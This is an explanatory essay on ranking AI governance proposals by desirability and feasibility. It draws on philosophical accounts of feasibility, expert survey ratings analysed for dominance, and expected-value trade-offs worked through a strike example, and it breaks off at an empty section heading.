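# Ranking governance proposals by desirability and feasibility: dominance, trade-offs and lexical priority

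## Desirability, feasibility and three ways of combining them

Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed many ways of governing artificial intelligence. People who must choose among them usually judge each proposal on its desirability, meaning how good it would be to have, and its feasibility, meaning how likely people are to bring it about if they try. The two judgments often favour different proposals. Philosophers and economists have worked out several rules for combining them into one ranking, and different rules can put different proposals first.

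Suppose a senator has time to push one AI bill this year. The strong bill would require every company that builds the most powerful AI systems to pass an outside safety test before releasing one. The weak bill would require them to publish their safety plans. She thinks the strong bill would do far more good, but her staff tell her it will probably fail, because the industry opposes it and the party leaders are lukewarm, while the weak bill will probably pass. Even if she accepts their forecast, she may still not know which bill to push.

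Desirability is how good a proposal would be if it were in place and working, whatever the chance of getting there. The strong bill is more desirable but less feasible. In ordinary talk, people often confuse the two. Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, points out that critics who call anarchism infeasible usually mean that a society without a state would lose too much personal security or distributive justice, which is a complaint about desirability. They rarely mean that nobody could bring such a society about. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, describes a similar mistake, in which someone declares a carbon-neutral economy infeasible after considering only a version without higher petrol prices.

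Some philosophers include the confusion in their definition, calling a proposal feasible when people can achieve it without undue costs. Southwood objects that a very costly option may still deserve consideration, since the alternatives may cost more. The definition would also distort a ranking on two scales, because the same cost would lower a proposal's score on both.

### Yes or no, more or less

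"Feasible" has two senses. In the binary sense, an option is either open to someone or closed. In the scalar sense, one option can be more feasible than another. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) offers a test for each sense, based on different kinds of constraint. An option is infeasible in the binary sense if it conflicts with a hard constraint, which is a limit that no effort can remove, such as logic or the laws of nature. Soft constraints, such as public opinion or existing institutions, can change. They lower an option's chance of success, so they affect only its scalar feasibility. The industry's opposition to the strong bill is a soft constraint. A clause requiring every company to score above the industry average on safety would conflict with a hard constraint, because not every company can be above average.

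Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, put both senses into symbols. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if someone has an action A that gives it any chance at all:

BF(O) if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0

Here P(O | A) is the probability of O given that the agent does A. The agent may be one person or a group that can decide and act together. Lawford-Smith's example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A nearby fruit-pickers' union can pick them all in time, but a lone picker cannot. A crowd of strangers with no way to coordinate does not count as an agent. Lawford-Smith also does not call global carbon neutrality feasible merely because every country could take steps that would add up to it, since that would ignore how hard it is to get them all to act.

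She keeps the binary test weak on purpose, because a strict one would throw out very good outcomes that people wrongly believe to be beyond reach. The price is that it removes very little. Both of the senator's bills pass it. To rank them she needs the scalar version:

SF(O) = P(O | best A)

The scalar feasibility of an outcome is its probability given the action most likely to bring it about. Suppose the senator can introduce the strong bill by itself, with a 5 per cent chance of passage, or attach it to a spending bill that Congress has to pass, with a 12 per cent chance. Its feasibility for her is then 12 per cent, the higher of the two.

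Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, advises against using a cut-off, such as one chance in ten, to turn degrees of feasibility back into a yes or no as a general policy, because it hides differences between options on the same side of the line. Low odds also do not always cancel a duty to try. In his example, a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first attempt. The chance is 1 in 52, but you plainly ought to draw a card.

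On Lawford-Smith's account, effort does not lower feasibility. Staging his wife's favourite opera may take all of a man's time and money, but it is still feasible if he has enough of both. Doubling your money by betting on black takes no effort, but it is less feasible because the bet fails slightly more than half the time. So if an exhausting campaign would almost certainly pass the strong bill, the bill is highly feasible. The senator still has reason to care about the exhaustion, but she should count it as a cost.

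### Getting there and staying there

A law achieves little if it is repealed within months of passing. Gilabert takes two questions from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whether we can get from here to there and whether we can stay there. The first is about accessibility, or how likely people are to reach an arrangement from where they are, and the second is about stability, or how likely the arrangement is to last once it exists. If the strong bill has a 12 per cent chance of passing and, once passed, a 50 per cent chance of surviving for ten years, the chance of getting ten years of the strong law is 6 per cent.

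Philosophers disagree about whether stability should count towards feasibility or desirability. Lawford-Smith counts it towards feasibility, arguing that political proposals come with an intended lifespan, stated or not. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, replies that an unstable state can be feasible, just as anyone can balance a spinning top on its point even though a nudge will tip it over. He treats stability as one thing that may make a state desirable. For a ranking, consistency matters more than which scale is chosen, because lowering a fragile law's score on both scales penalises it twice.

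### Success if someone tries

An act can be feasible even if it is very unlikely to happen. The philosopher David Estlund observed that it is easy to dance like a chicken in front of your boss, and that you will almost certainly never do it. If feasibility were the probability of the event, the dance would be infeasible, which is absurd. The consequences are worse when the act is a duty, because a government that refused to house refugees could cite its refusal as proof that housing them was infeasible. Lawford-Smith measures the chance of success on the assumption that the agent chooses to act, because she does not want "to let agents off the moral hook".

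The assumption covers only the agent in question. Other people's motives remain soft constraints, so the same outcome can be feasible for one agent and nearly infeasible for another, and a feasibility claim has to specify the agent. Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving, but Australia can do little to take in North Korean immigrants unless he does. Similarly, the leaders who control the votes could pass the strong AI bill without much trouble, while a single senator probably could not.

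A bill's feasibility differs from a forecast of whether it will pass. If the senator would have a 12 per cent chance of passing the strong bill by trying, and there is a one in four chance that she will try, then an outside observer should put the chance of passage at 3 per cent, assuming nobody else takes the bill up. A company planning its budget can use that forecast, but the senator needs the 12 per cent figure to decide whether to try.

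The conditional approach has difficulty with cases where a person cannot bring himself to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and sees someone drowning among harmless ones. He would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no prospect of his trying. Lawford-Smith makes an exception for severe pathologies. Gilabert instead changes the definition, so that an outcome counts as feasible only if the agent can try to bring it about and it would occur if he tried. Gilabert also distinguishes deciding, acting and getting the result, and an agent may fail at any of these stages.

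Ordinary weakness is harder to classify than phobia. Gilabert describes Celeste, a gifted party leader who has held power for a long time. At her best she would do more for social justice than her likely successor, Delia, but she has good reason to fear that power will corrupt her and that Delia would then do more. Celeste's ability to resist corruption suggests that she should stay, but she probably won't resist it, which suggests that she should step down. Gilabert admits that his intuitions conflict. One option he suggests is for her to step down and work to change the party's rules so that corruption tempts leaders less.

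### Rival accounts of feasibility

Wiens thinks that Lawford-Smith gives the binary sense of feasibility too small a role. When Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said that 2017 was not feasible as a starting date for an African free trade area, he was using the word in its yes-or-no sense to talk about economic conditions, not logic or physics. Wiens also argues that money, institutions and culture have hard limits, even if nobody can say exactly where they lie, and that ordinary usage counts at least some of an agent's own motives among the constraints.

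Wiens's alternative starts from the production possibility frontier, which marks the limit of the combinations of goods an economy can make with its labour, capital and technology. He widens the inputs to cover everything people need for political change, including institutional capacity and the will to act. A state of affairs is feasible only if people can reach a stock of resources that would enable them to realise it. The stock can grow, since a government can use political will now on reforms that make later cooperation easier. But resources used for one purpose are not available for another. Suppose a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and 15 million dollars. If people can raise each of these separately but not all four together, the reform is infeasible.

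In his formal model, Wiens describes a possible world at a given time by its stock of resources, the ways of converting one resource into another, the causal processes that turn resources into results, and the state of affairs itself. Every feasible state belongs to a world that the actual world could still become. Philosophers call this restricted possibility, meaning what is possible given present circumstances, which is much less than logic alone would allow.

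Southwood's main objection is that the test lets flukes pass. In some world that ours could still become, he wins ten lotteries in a single day, and nobody would call that feasible. Wiens can partly answer this, because he offers his test only as a necessary condition, so passing it does not make an outcome feasible. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends the division between hard and soft constraints. He argues that if money has an absolute limit, that limit was a hard constraint all along, and it does not make every other financial obstacle hard. His example is American healthcare. Other rich countries have better and cheaper systems, and the United States has the resources for reform. Voters, politicians and interest groups prevent it, but persuasion or political bargaining can move them.

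Silva also resists the demand that everything be feasible together. You can find out whether you can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without checking whether you could also cook every other dish you like. He would assess each goal alone and consider combinations only when someone has to decide what to do overall. That order suits a ranking of proposals, but Wiens still has a good point about the final choice, since the senator may be able to pass either of two AI bills but lack the favours to pass both. Hamlin (2017) discusses this kind of "co-feasibility" throughout *Feasibility Four Ways* and considers the difference between the two accounts relatively minor.

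Wiens sets degrees of feasibility aside, so his frontier can rule out proposals but cannot rank the rest. Lawford-Smith's account supplies the probabilities needed to say how much less feasible the strong bill is than the weak one.

Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, doubts that anyone has to choose a single account of feasibility, because people use feasibility judgments for several purposes. One is to decide which options deserve discussion at all. Southwood (2022), in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, treats this as the only purpose, on the ground that it makes no sense to decide for or against something we cannot do. Carey replies that degrees of feasibility still matter once discussion has started. People also use feasibility judgments to assign blame, which requires knowing what would have happened if someone had tried. Sometimes they use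 them to compare a plan with similar plans that have succeeded elsewhere, or to make a prediction, which has to include the chance that nobody will try.

Carey's example of prediction is a group campaigning against capital punishment. The group has reason to believe that the expense of executions will persuade most voters and that appeals to human dignity will not, so it would be irresponsible to plan as if voters cared about dignity. This is right, but it does not require a new sense of feasibility. Lawford-Smith already counts the voters' indifference as a soft constraint on the campaign, because the voters are other people from the campaigners' point of view. Her account differs from Carey's predictive sense where agents doubt their own resolve, as Celeste does. A coalition that may lose interest halfway through a five-year campaign is in Celeste's position and should look at both numbers.

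### What would be best and what to do now

Gilabert distinguishes two kinds of judgment about what ought to happen. Evaluative judgments concern what would be best, setting feasibility aside as if every option would succeed with probability 1. Prescriptive judgments concern what to do given the constraints we actually face. He illustrates this with three economies. The first is largely deregulated, the second adds good public education and similar support for people from poorer families, and the third also supplements the wages of less talented workers. Someone who thinks it unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own will rank the third economy highest and the first lowest. If the third is infeasible, that person should pursue the second.

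The evaluative ranking is still useful when the top option is unavailable. People can use it to choose among the remaining options, to know what to switch to if the obstacle disappears, and to decide what to work towards in the meantime if their own efforts could remove it. For example, a senator who settles for the weak bill and forgets why she preferred the strong one may not notice when the strong one has enough votes to pass.

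A separate dispute is whether infeasibility makes a goal less just. Cohen held that the basic principles of justice do not depend on what anyone can achieve. Gheaus (2013), in *The feasibility constraint on the concept of justice*, agrees, and accepts that there can therefore be injustice without perpetrators. One of her cases is a natural disaster that nobody could have prevented and whose harm nobody can repair. The victims are worse off through no fault of their own, and she wants to be able to call their situation unjust. She argues that this gives people an ideal to aim at, since they never know the limits of collective action for certain.

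Wiens (2013), in *‘Going Evaluative’ To Save Justice From Feasibility*, calls this a Pyrrhic victory. He says nobody thought that feasibility limited evaluative claims. The feasibility requirement applies to duties, and if "just" means only "good in a certain respect", calling something just no longer implies that anyone has a duty to act. He is willing to call the disaster deeply regrettable and unfair, as long as this doesn't imply a duty to do the impossible. Gheaus also argues that justice can require us to try to expand what is feasible. Wiens accepts that we may have such a duty, provided that we are able to try.

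Wiens seems to have the stronger position in this exchange, though the two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Southwood finds a case that neither the evaluative nor the prescriptive reading handles well. If it is infeasible for Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum seekers this week, saying only that the world would be more just without them seems too lenient, because we also want to criticise Australia for still having them. He suggests that feasibility limits the claims we use to decide what to do, but not the claims we use to hold someone to account.

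Proposals can be ranked on two scales without settling this dispute. The ranking needs desirability in the evaluative sense, scored as if success were certain, so that the obstacles to a proposal count only once, under feasibility. Combining the scores then gives the prescriptive judgment. Philosophers draw a related distinction between whole theories. Ideal theory aims to describe the perfectly just or best arrangement, and non-ideal theory concerns what to do when that arrangement is absent or out of reach. Philosophers disagree about how much ideal theory helps in practice.

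### Three rules and three proposals

Dominance ranks one option above another when the first is at least as good on both desirability and feasibility and better on at least one of them. A trade-off allows a large enough gain on one scale to make up for a loss on the other, as when people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Lexical priority ranks options on one scale and uses the other only to break ties.

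Dominance does not rank the senator's two bills, since each is better than the other on one scale. A trade-off favours the strong bill if it is good enough to make up for its poor odds. Lexical priority favours the strong bill if desirability comes first and the weak bill if feasibility does. She could know every fact about both bills and still have to choose among these three rules.

The same difficulty arises with larger proposals for governing advanced AI. Licensing would forbid companies to develop or release certain AI systems without a government's permission. Compute controls would restrict or track access to computing power, mostly the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. A pause would stop development of AI systems beyond some level of capability, either for a set time or until agreed conditions hold. One government can impose licensing or compute controls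 within its own borders, but a worldwide pause needs many governments to act together because no single body can decide for all of them.

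## Dominance: an expert panel that rated AI policies on both scales

Dominance is the easiest of the three rules to accept, because it ranks one option above another only when the first is better on one scale and at least as good on the other. This is sometimes called weak dominance, to distinguish it from strict dominance, where the higher option is better on both scales.

Suppose the senator's staff draft a third bill, which would require companies to publish safety plans only for the systems they sell to the government. It would do less good than the weak bill, which covers everything they build. If the staff give the weak bill a 60 per cent chance of passing and the narrow one 40 per cent, the weak bill strictly dominates the narrow one. If both have a 60 per cent chance, the weak bill weakly dominates it. In either case the senator can drop the narrow bill. The strong and weak bills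 remain, and both are undominated, meaning no available option dominates them.

So far she has needed only the order of the bills on each scale. Her staff could replace 60 and 40 per cent with "more likely" and "less likely", or any other labels that keep the order, without changing the result. She also doesn't need to know how to weigh one scale against the other, such as how much good one extra point of probability is worth.

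Dominance gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The rankings it does give are consistent. If one bill dominates a second, and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third. Two unranked bills are not tied. If they were, any small improvement to one would put it ahead, but raising the strong bill's chance of passing from 12 to 13 per cent still leaves it unranked against the weak bill.

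### The European ratings

Few researchers have asked experts to rate the same AI policies for both desirability and feasibility. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) did so for Europe in *Governing rapid technological change*, using a Policy Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi survey, researchers question a panel of experts anonymously over several rounds and report the group's answers in between, so that the experts can revise their own and perhaps converge. A Policy Delphi is a variant meant to map disagreement. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts in April 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Of the 22 who answered the first round, eight were academics, seven worked for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, five were EU policymakers and two came from industry.

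In the first round, the experts rated eight statements about the future of AI policy for likelihood, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and for desirability, from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable). They did not revise these ratings, because the second round asked different questions. To measure agreement, the researchers added up the shares of neighbouring answers, such as "likely" and "very likely". They called consensus high at about 80 per cent, medium at 70 and low at 60.

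Six of the statements describe something that a policymaker might aim for. The table gives their average ratings and applies dominance to them.

| Statement, shortened | Probability | Desirability | Statements that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global instruments for AI governance exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 | none |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 | global instruments |
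| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.09 | 3.95 | none |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | none |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 | AI Office |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | all five others |

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and the AI Office enforces its rules on general-purpose models.

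Ojanen and colleagues conclude that there is a "desirability-probability gap", with experts rating the most desirable policies among the least probable. The averages support this only in part. Global instruments and citizen panels rank first and second on desirability but fourth and fifth on probability. However, severe restriction ranks last on both scales, and all six probability averages fall between 2.68 and 3.23, close to the neutral midpoint. Some gap is also guaranteed once the dominated statements are removed, because any remaining option that is more desirable than another must be less probable, or it would dominate the other.

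Global instruments strictly dominate severe restriction on the averages. The paper's percentages imply that six of 22 experts thought global instruments likely or very likely, compared with three for severe restriction. Eighteen of 21 thought global instruments desirable or very desirable, compared with ten for severe restriction.

Averages assume that the step from "unlikely" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "likely", but the labels only give an order. The comparison here doesn't depend on that assumption. On probability, eight experts rated global instruments below neutral, compared with ten for severe restriction, and 16 rated them neutral or below, compared with 19. The numbers are equal at the other cut-offs. Because global instruments never have more experts at or below a cut-off, they would have the higher average under any set of numbers that rises with the labels.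 The same is true of desirability. Both statements have a median probability of 3, so global instruments only weakly dominate on medians.

Dominance does not rank global instruments against a powerful AI Office, because the experts rated the AI Office more probable (3.23 against 2.91) but less desirable (3.91 against 4.38). Anyone choosing which to pursue must decide how much probability to give up for a given gain in desirability. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) also leave that choice to the user in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, which presents a tool that scores AI proposals on several dimensions and displays the trade-offs.

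A dominated option may still be worth pursuing. Global instruments dominate citizen panels, but the EU could support a global treaty and also set up citizen panels, so the dominance matters only if someone has time or money for just one of them. If treaty talks collapsed, citizen panels would be the most desirable statement left, so nothing would dominate them.

### Forecasts in place of proposals

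The probability ratings forecast what will happen, which differs from the chance of success if someone tries. An expert who thinks governments could easily restrict large models but don't want to should answer "very unlikely". Ojanen and colleagues sometimes write as if "probable" and "feasible" meant the same thing, but their scale measured only probability.

The statements also have different deadlines, "in the next few years" for severe restriction and the end of the decade for global instruments. An event is more likely to occur over a longer period, and this alone might explain a gap of 0.23 points.

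The wording of the restriction statement is also a problem, because it mentions open-source models and gives safety as the reason. One expert commented that the safety perspective was insufficient by itself and that concentration of power was the major risk. Such an expert could rate the statement low but still favour restricting the largest companies for other reasons. The 3.33 should not be read as the panel's view of licensing or of a pause.

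The two statements missing from the table describe bad outcomes. One is that AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up, which has an average probability of 4.18 and an average desirability of 1.67. Nobody would choose this outcome, but nothing dominates it because it is the most probable of the eight statements. The same problem arises with real options whenever one of them is to do nothing. The senator is certain to succeed at introducing no bill, so a bill with any risk of failure cannot dominate inaction, however much good it would do.

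### How much uncertainty dominance can survive

With 22 experts, an average could easily have come out differently. A rough 95 per cent range for an average is the average plus or minus twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For desirability, the ranges are 4.0 to 4.8 for global instruments and 2.9 to 3.8 for severe restriction. They do not overlap, so the panel's preference is fairly secure. For probability, the ranges are 2.5 to 3.3 and 2.3 to 3.1, which mostly overlap. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes a random sample and these experts are the minority who answered an email.

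If one statement's ranges lie entirely above another's on both scales, it dominates wherever the true values fall within those ranges. No pair of statements in the table passes this test, because the probability ranges all overlap. Global instruments are clearly more desirable than severe restriction, but they may be slightly less probable, in which case neither would dominate.

One option can still dominate another when their ranges overlap. Suppose the weak bill's chance of passing is anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on who wins the next election, and an otherwise identical bill that covers fewer companies is always five percentage points less likely to pass. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the weak bill is more likely to pass whoever wins. When the same events affect both options, separate ranges cannot show whether the order could change. The same experts rated all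 the statements in the European survey, so comparing each expert's own ratings of two statements would test dominance better than comparing ranges.

One expert could have changed the set of undominated statements. Public infrastructure scored 0.04 points higher than the AI Office on desirability. If one expert had rated the AI Office one point more desirable, the gap would have closed, and the AI Office would have dominated public infrastructure because it was rated more probable.

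One option can also dominate another on average even if no expert rates it higher on both scales. Suppose one expert gives option X a 5 for probability and a 2 for desirability, and gives option Y a 2 and a 3. Another expert gives X a 2 and a 5, and Y a 3 and a 2. Each expert rates X higher on one scale and lower on the other, but X averages 3.5 on both scales and Y averages 2.5, so X dominates. Disagreement of this kind may well have occurred in the European panel, whose ratings of public infrastructure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.32 on a five-point scale.

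Ratings also go out of date. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented, and they saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules, rather than the broad multilateral treaties in the European statement. Respondents made only forecasts, so their answers have no bearing on desirability. But if a new European panel took the same view and lowered its rating of global instruments by a quarter of a point, and nothing else changed, global instruments would no longer dominate severe restriction.

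### Why a single winner is rare

Dominance leaves a single winner only if the same option ranks first on both scales. If the two rankings were unrelated and had no ties, the chance of this would be one in six with six options and one in 105 with 105 options.

The number of options likely to survive is also easy to work out. List the options from most to least desirable. An option is undominated if it is more feasible than everything above it on the list. The top option always passes. The second passes with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, because when the rankings are unrelated each option is equally likely to be the most feasible so far. The expected number of undominated options among n is therefore

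1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For six options this is 2.45, so the three undominated statements in the table are about what chance would produce. For 105 options it is a little over five. Dominance can therefore shorten a long list a great deal, but it does little for a short one. More ambitious bills usually attract more opposition, so the two rankings of real proposals are often opposed, and then more options survive. If the rankings are exact opposites, as with the senator's strong and weak bills, all the options survive.

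### Other surveys that used two scales

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They could also mark a measure as not technically feasible. At least 91 per cent of the experts considered each measure feasible.

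The feasibility ratings hardly vary, so the ranking depends on effectiveness. For example, between 70 and 91 per cent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, compared with 62 to 87 per cent for independent audits before release. Since 98 per cent thought each measure feasible, incident reporting comes out ahead on the lowest and highest figures, though a full test would compare the two measures risk by risk. Risk assessments before release scored 70 to 86 per cent on effectiveness and 99 per cent on feasibility. Incident reporting fails to dominate them only because of the one-point difference in feasibility, which is less than one expert's share of a panel of 76.

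The questions assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. These assumptions suit a desirability scale, which should leave out how hard it would be to bring those conditions about. They also mean the survey contains no information about political feasibility.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) did ask about politics in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. In January and February 2025, they questioned 24 US experts in three rounds for the research institute RAND about the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors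 the least promising. By the end, they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

Audits did well with the 76 experts and badly with the 24. The panels may have disagreed, but the question also changed from whether audits would work to whether they were desirable and feasible as policy. We can't tell from an overall verdict such as "least promising" which scale the mandatory measures did badly on. If voluntary standards are more feasible but less desirable than mandatory ones, neither dominates, and the verdict depends on how the experts weighed feasibility against desirability.

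Desirability ratings also depend on who is on the panel. In the second European round, 80 per cent of the experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel included few people from industry, which may have increased its faith in formal regulation. Size alone would not fix this, and some large panels have studied other questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which risks matter most, not what to do about them.

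The best pair of questions comes from a survey about research rather than policy. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas from a list of 105 on importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars in damage. Tractability meant that an extra 10 million dollars over two years would lead to significant progress. The importance question assumes success, and the tractability question specifies a budget and a deadline, which the European statements lacked.

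Only two of the top 15 areas in the published ranking are undominated within that group. Research on how new capabilities emerge as models grow scored 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, and tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities scored 4.67 and 4.33. But just three experts rated the importance of each. If one of them had given the research on emerging capabilities a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen to 4.67, and the tests would have dominated it. Work on detecting hidden capabilities is dominated, although its scores of 4.38 and 4.25 are much more reliable because 16 experts rated it.

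O'Brien and colleagues chose their top 15 by multiplying importance by tractability, which already trades one off against the other. An area with scores of 3.0 and 4.8 would have a product of 14.4, too low to make the list, even though no area on the list would dominate it.

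## Trade-offs: a strike for higher pay

When one option is more desirable and another more feasible, dominance does not rank them. To choose, people have to decide how much desirability or feasibility they would give up to gain more of the other. Gilabert describes workers planning a strike and deciding whether to demand a raise of 10 per cent or 20 per cent. The larger raise is more desirable, and both are possible, but the workers are very likely to win 10 per cent and very unlikely to win 20. Gilabert thinks that workers in severe poverty should settle for 10 per cent, and that workers who are better off have less reason to avoid the risk.

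Gilabert doesn't attach numbers to the example, but Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, borrows a formula from decision theory that shows how the two considerations combine:

U(A) = Σ V(O) × P(O | A), summed over every possible outcome O

U(A) is the expected value of taking action A, and V(O) is how good outcome O would be. P(O | A) is, as before, the probability of O if the agent does A.

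Suppose the workers have a 0.9 chance of winning a 10 per cent raise and a 0.3 chance of winning 20 per cent. Suppose also that each percentage point is worth 1 and that a failed strike leaves pay unchanged, which is worth 0.

Demand 10 per cent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Demand 20 per cent: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6

The workers should demand 10 per cent. The larger demand would be equally good if its chance of success were 0.45 (its break-even chance), since 0.45 × 20 is also 9. The union needs to know only whether the true chance is above or below 0.45, so an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4 from its advisers is enough.

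When failure is worth 0, the trade-off between desirability and feasibility depends on ratios, so an option with half the chance of success has to be twice as good to be equally worth pursuing. The senator's weak AI bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing and her strong bill has 12 per cent. She should push the strong bill if it would do more than five times as much good as the weak one.

### The cost of failure

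Workers usually lose something when a strike fails, such as wages or jobs. Suppose this loss is as bad for them as a 10 per cent raise would be good, so that failure is worth −10.

Demand 10 per cent: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

Demand 20 per cent: 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1

The larger demand is now worse than not striking at all, and its break-even chance has risen to 0.6, because 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. In general, if the smaller gain is worth s and has probability p, the larger gain is worth l, and failure costs c whichever demand the workers make, then

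break-even chance of the larger demand = p × (s + c) / (l + c)

As the cost of failure grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the break-even chance approaches p. At a cost of 50 it is already 0.77. The possible gains then matter very little, so the workers should choose almost entirely by their chance of success.

This is one reason poorer workers should be more cautious. A month without pay might use up a comfortable worker's savings, but it could get a poor worker evicted. The other reason is that the first part of a raise may matter more to poor workers than the rest. If the first 10 per cent pays the rent and the next 10 covers less urgent things, a 10 per cent raise might be worth 10 and a 20 per cent raise only 14. With a failure cost of 10, the break-even chance rises again, from 0.6 to 0.75.

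Both reasons concern the values that go into the formula, but people can also question whether to add up value times probability at all. The formula is risk-neutral, so it counts a 0.5 chance of 20 as exactly as good as a certain 10, and it lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh a safe and substantial benefit. Brennan (2014), in *Feasibility in Optimizing Ethics*, admits that risk neutrality about desirability is a "quite specific assumption" that he has done nothing to justify. A cautious union could reject it and require a chance of success above the break-even point, even after counting every hardship.

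A defeat might also use up the senator's favours and make colleagues wary of her next bill. If that harm is half as large as the benefit of the weak bill, the strong bill has to be seven times as good as the weak one, rather than five times. But a risky bill looks better if doing nothing is dangerous. Lawford-Smith says we should be reluctant to take an action with a 50 per cent chance of the desired outcome and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, unless our present circumstances are so unstable that the gamble is worth it.

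### Demands and results

So far each strike has ended in complete success or complete failure. Real employers make counter-offers. Suppose that a demand for 20 per cent has a 0.3 chance of winning 20, a 0.5 chance of ending in a settlement at 10, and a 0.2 chance of failing. If failure costs 10, the expected value is

0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 9

This is better than the 8 for demanding 10 per cent, so the workers should demand 20 per cent even though they are unlikely to get it.

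The formula can produce this answer because it ranks actions. A feasibility score for "a 20 per cent raise" would miss it, since the score covers only one possible result of the demand. Brennan also argues that we should evaluate actions, which the person seeking advice controls, and treat feasibility as a question about their consequences. Lawford-Smith has a similar example about carbon emissions. Suppose zero emissions worldwide is strictly infeasible, but a campaign for zero would probably achieve a two-thirds cut, while a campaign for a two-thirds cut would probably achieve only one-third. She thinks policymakers should make the two-thirds cut their goal and campaign for zero. This is coherent, but it means asking the public for something the organisers know they cannot get, and some people will object to that as dishonest.

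Breaking a low probability into steps can show how to raise it. A strike succeeds only if enough workers join, they hold out, and management gives in. If those chances are 0.75, 0.8 and 0.5, each given that the previous step succeeded, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. In Gilabert's example, two workers face different obstacles. John finds it hard to speak boldly to management, and Maria is tempted to let others strike for her. If the union sends a better negotiator than John and this raises the last chance from 0.5 to 0.75, the overall chance becomes 0.45. That is the break-even chance when a failed strike leaves the workers no worse off, so one change in the delegation could make the larger demand worth considering. Gilabert thinks people can have a duty to improve their odds in this way.

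Lawford-Smith adds the available evidence E to the formula, so the probability becomes P(O | A & E). The ranking can then change when the evidence does, without either ranking being a mistake. If the union learns that the company has just won a large contract and can't risk failing to deliver it, the chance of winning a 20 per cent raise goes up, and the union may rightly change its mind.

### Scoring each scale and multiplying

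When listing every outcome of every action is impractical, Lawford-Smith suggests scoring each outcome on how feasible it is and how good it would be, then looking for the best combination of the two scores. A common way to combine them is to multiply them, as O'Brien and colleagues did to choose their top research areas.

Lawford-Smith also gives the main objection to the shortcut, that it ignores what happens on failure. She compares an outcome with an 80 per cent chance of success and one with a 70 per cent chance. The remaining 20 per cent might be a risk of catastrophe, and the remaining 30 per cent a chance of something much better than the intended outcome. If both intended outcomes are worth 10, the catastrophe −50 and the better result 20, the shortcut gives 8 for the first option and 7 for the second. The full formula gives −2 and 13.

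She offers two replies. The first is to count the risk of disaster as part of an option's desirability. This would work arithmetically, but the chance of failure would then affect both scores. The second is that every shortcut makes mistakes, and this one is justified if it is right in most cases. But the frequency of mistakes is the wrong test, because a method that is right nine times out of ten can still be a bad one if the tenth case is a catastrophe. Lawford-Smith uses a better test in her later article, accepting the shortcut as long as its convenience outweighs the harm from its errors.

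A small repair removes much of the problem. For each proposal, ask how good success would be, how likely it is, and how bad failure would be. If success is worth V, failure is worth F and the chance of success is p, the expected value is

pV + (1 − p)F = F + p(V − F)

When F is the same for every proposal, multiplying the two scores gives the right ranking, as long as the desirability score measures the improvement over failure. If F differs between proposals, no pair of scores is enough to rank them.

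### Survey scores and their labels

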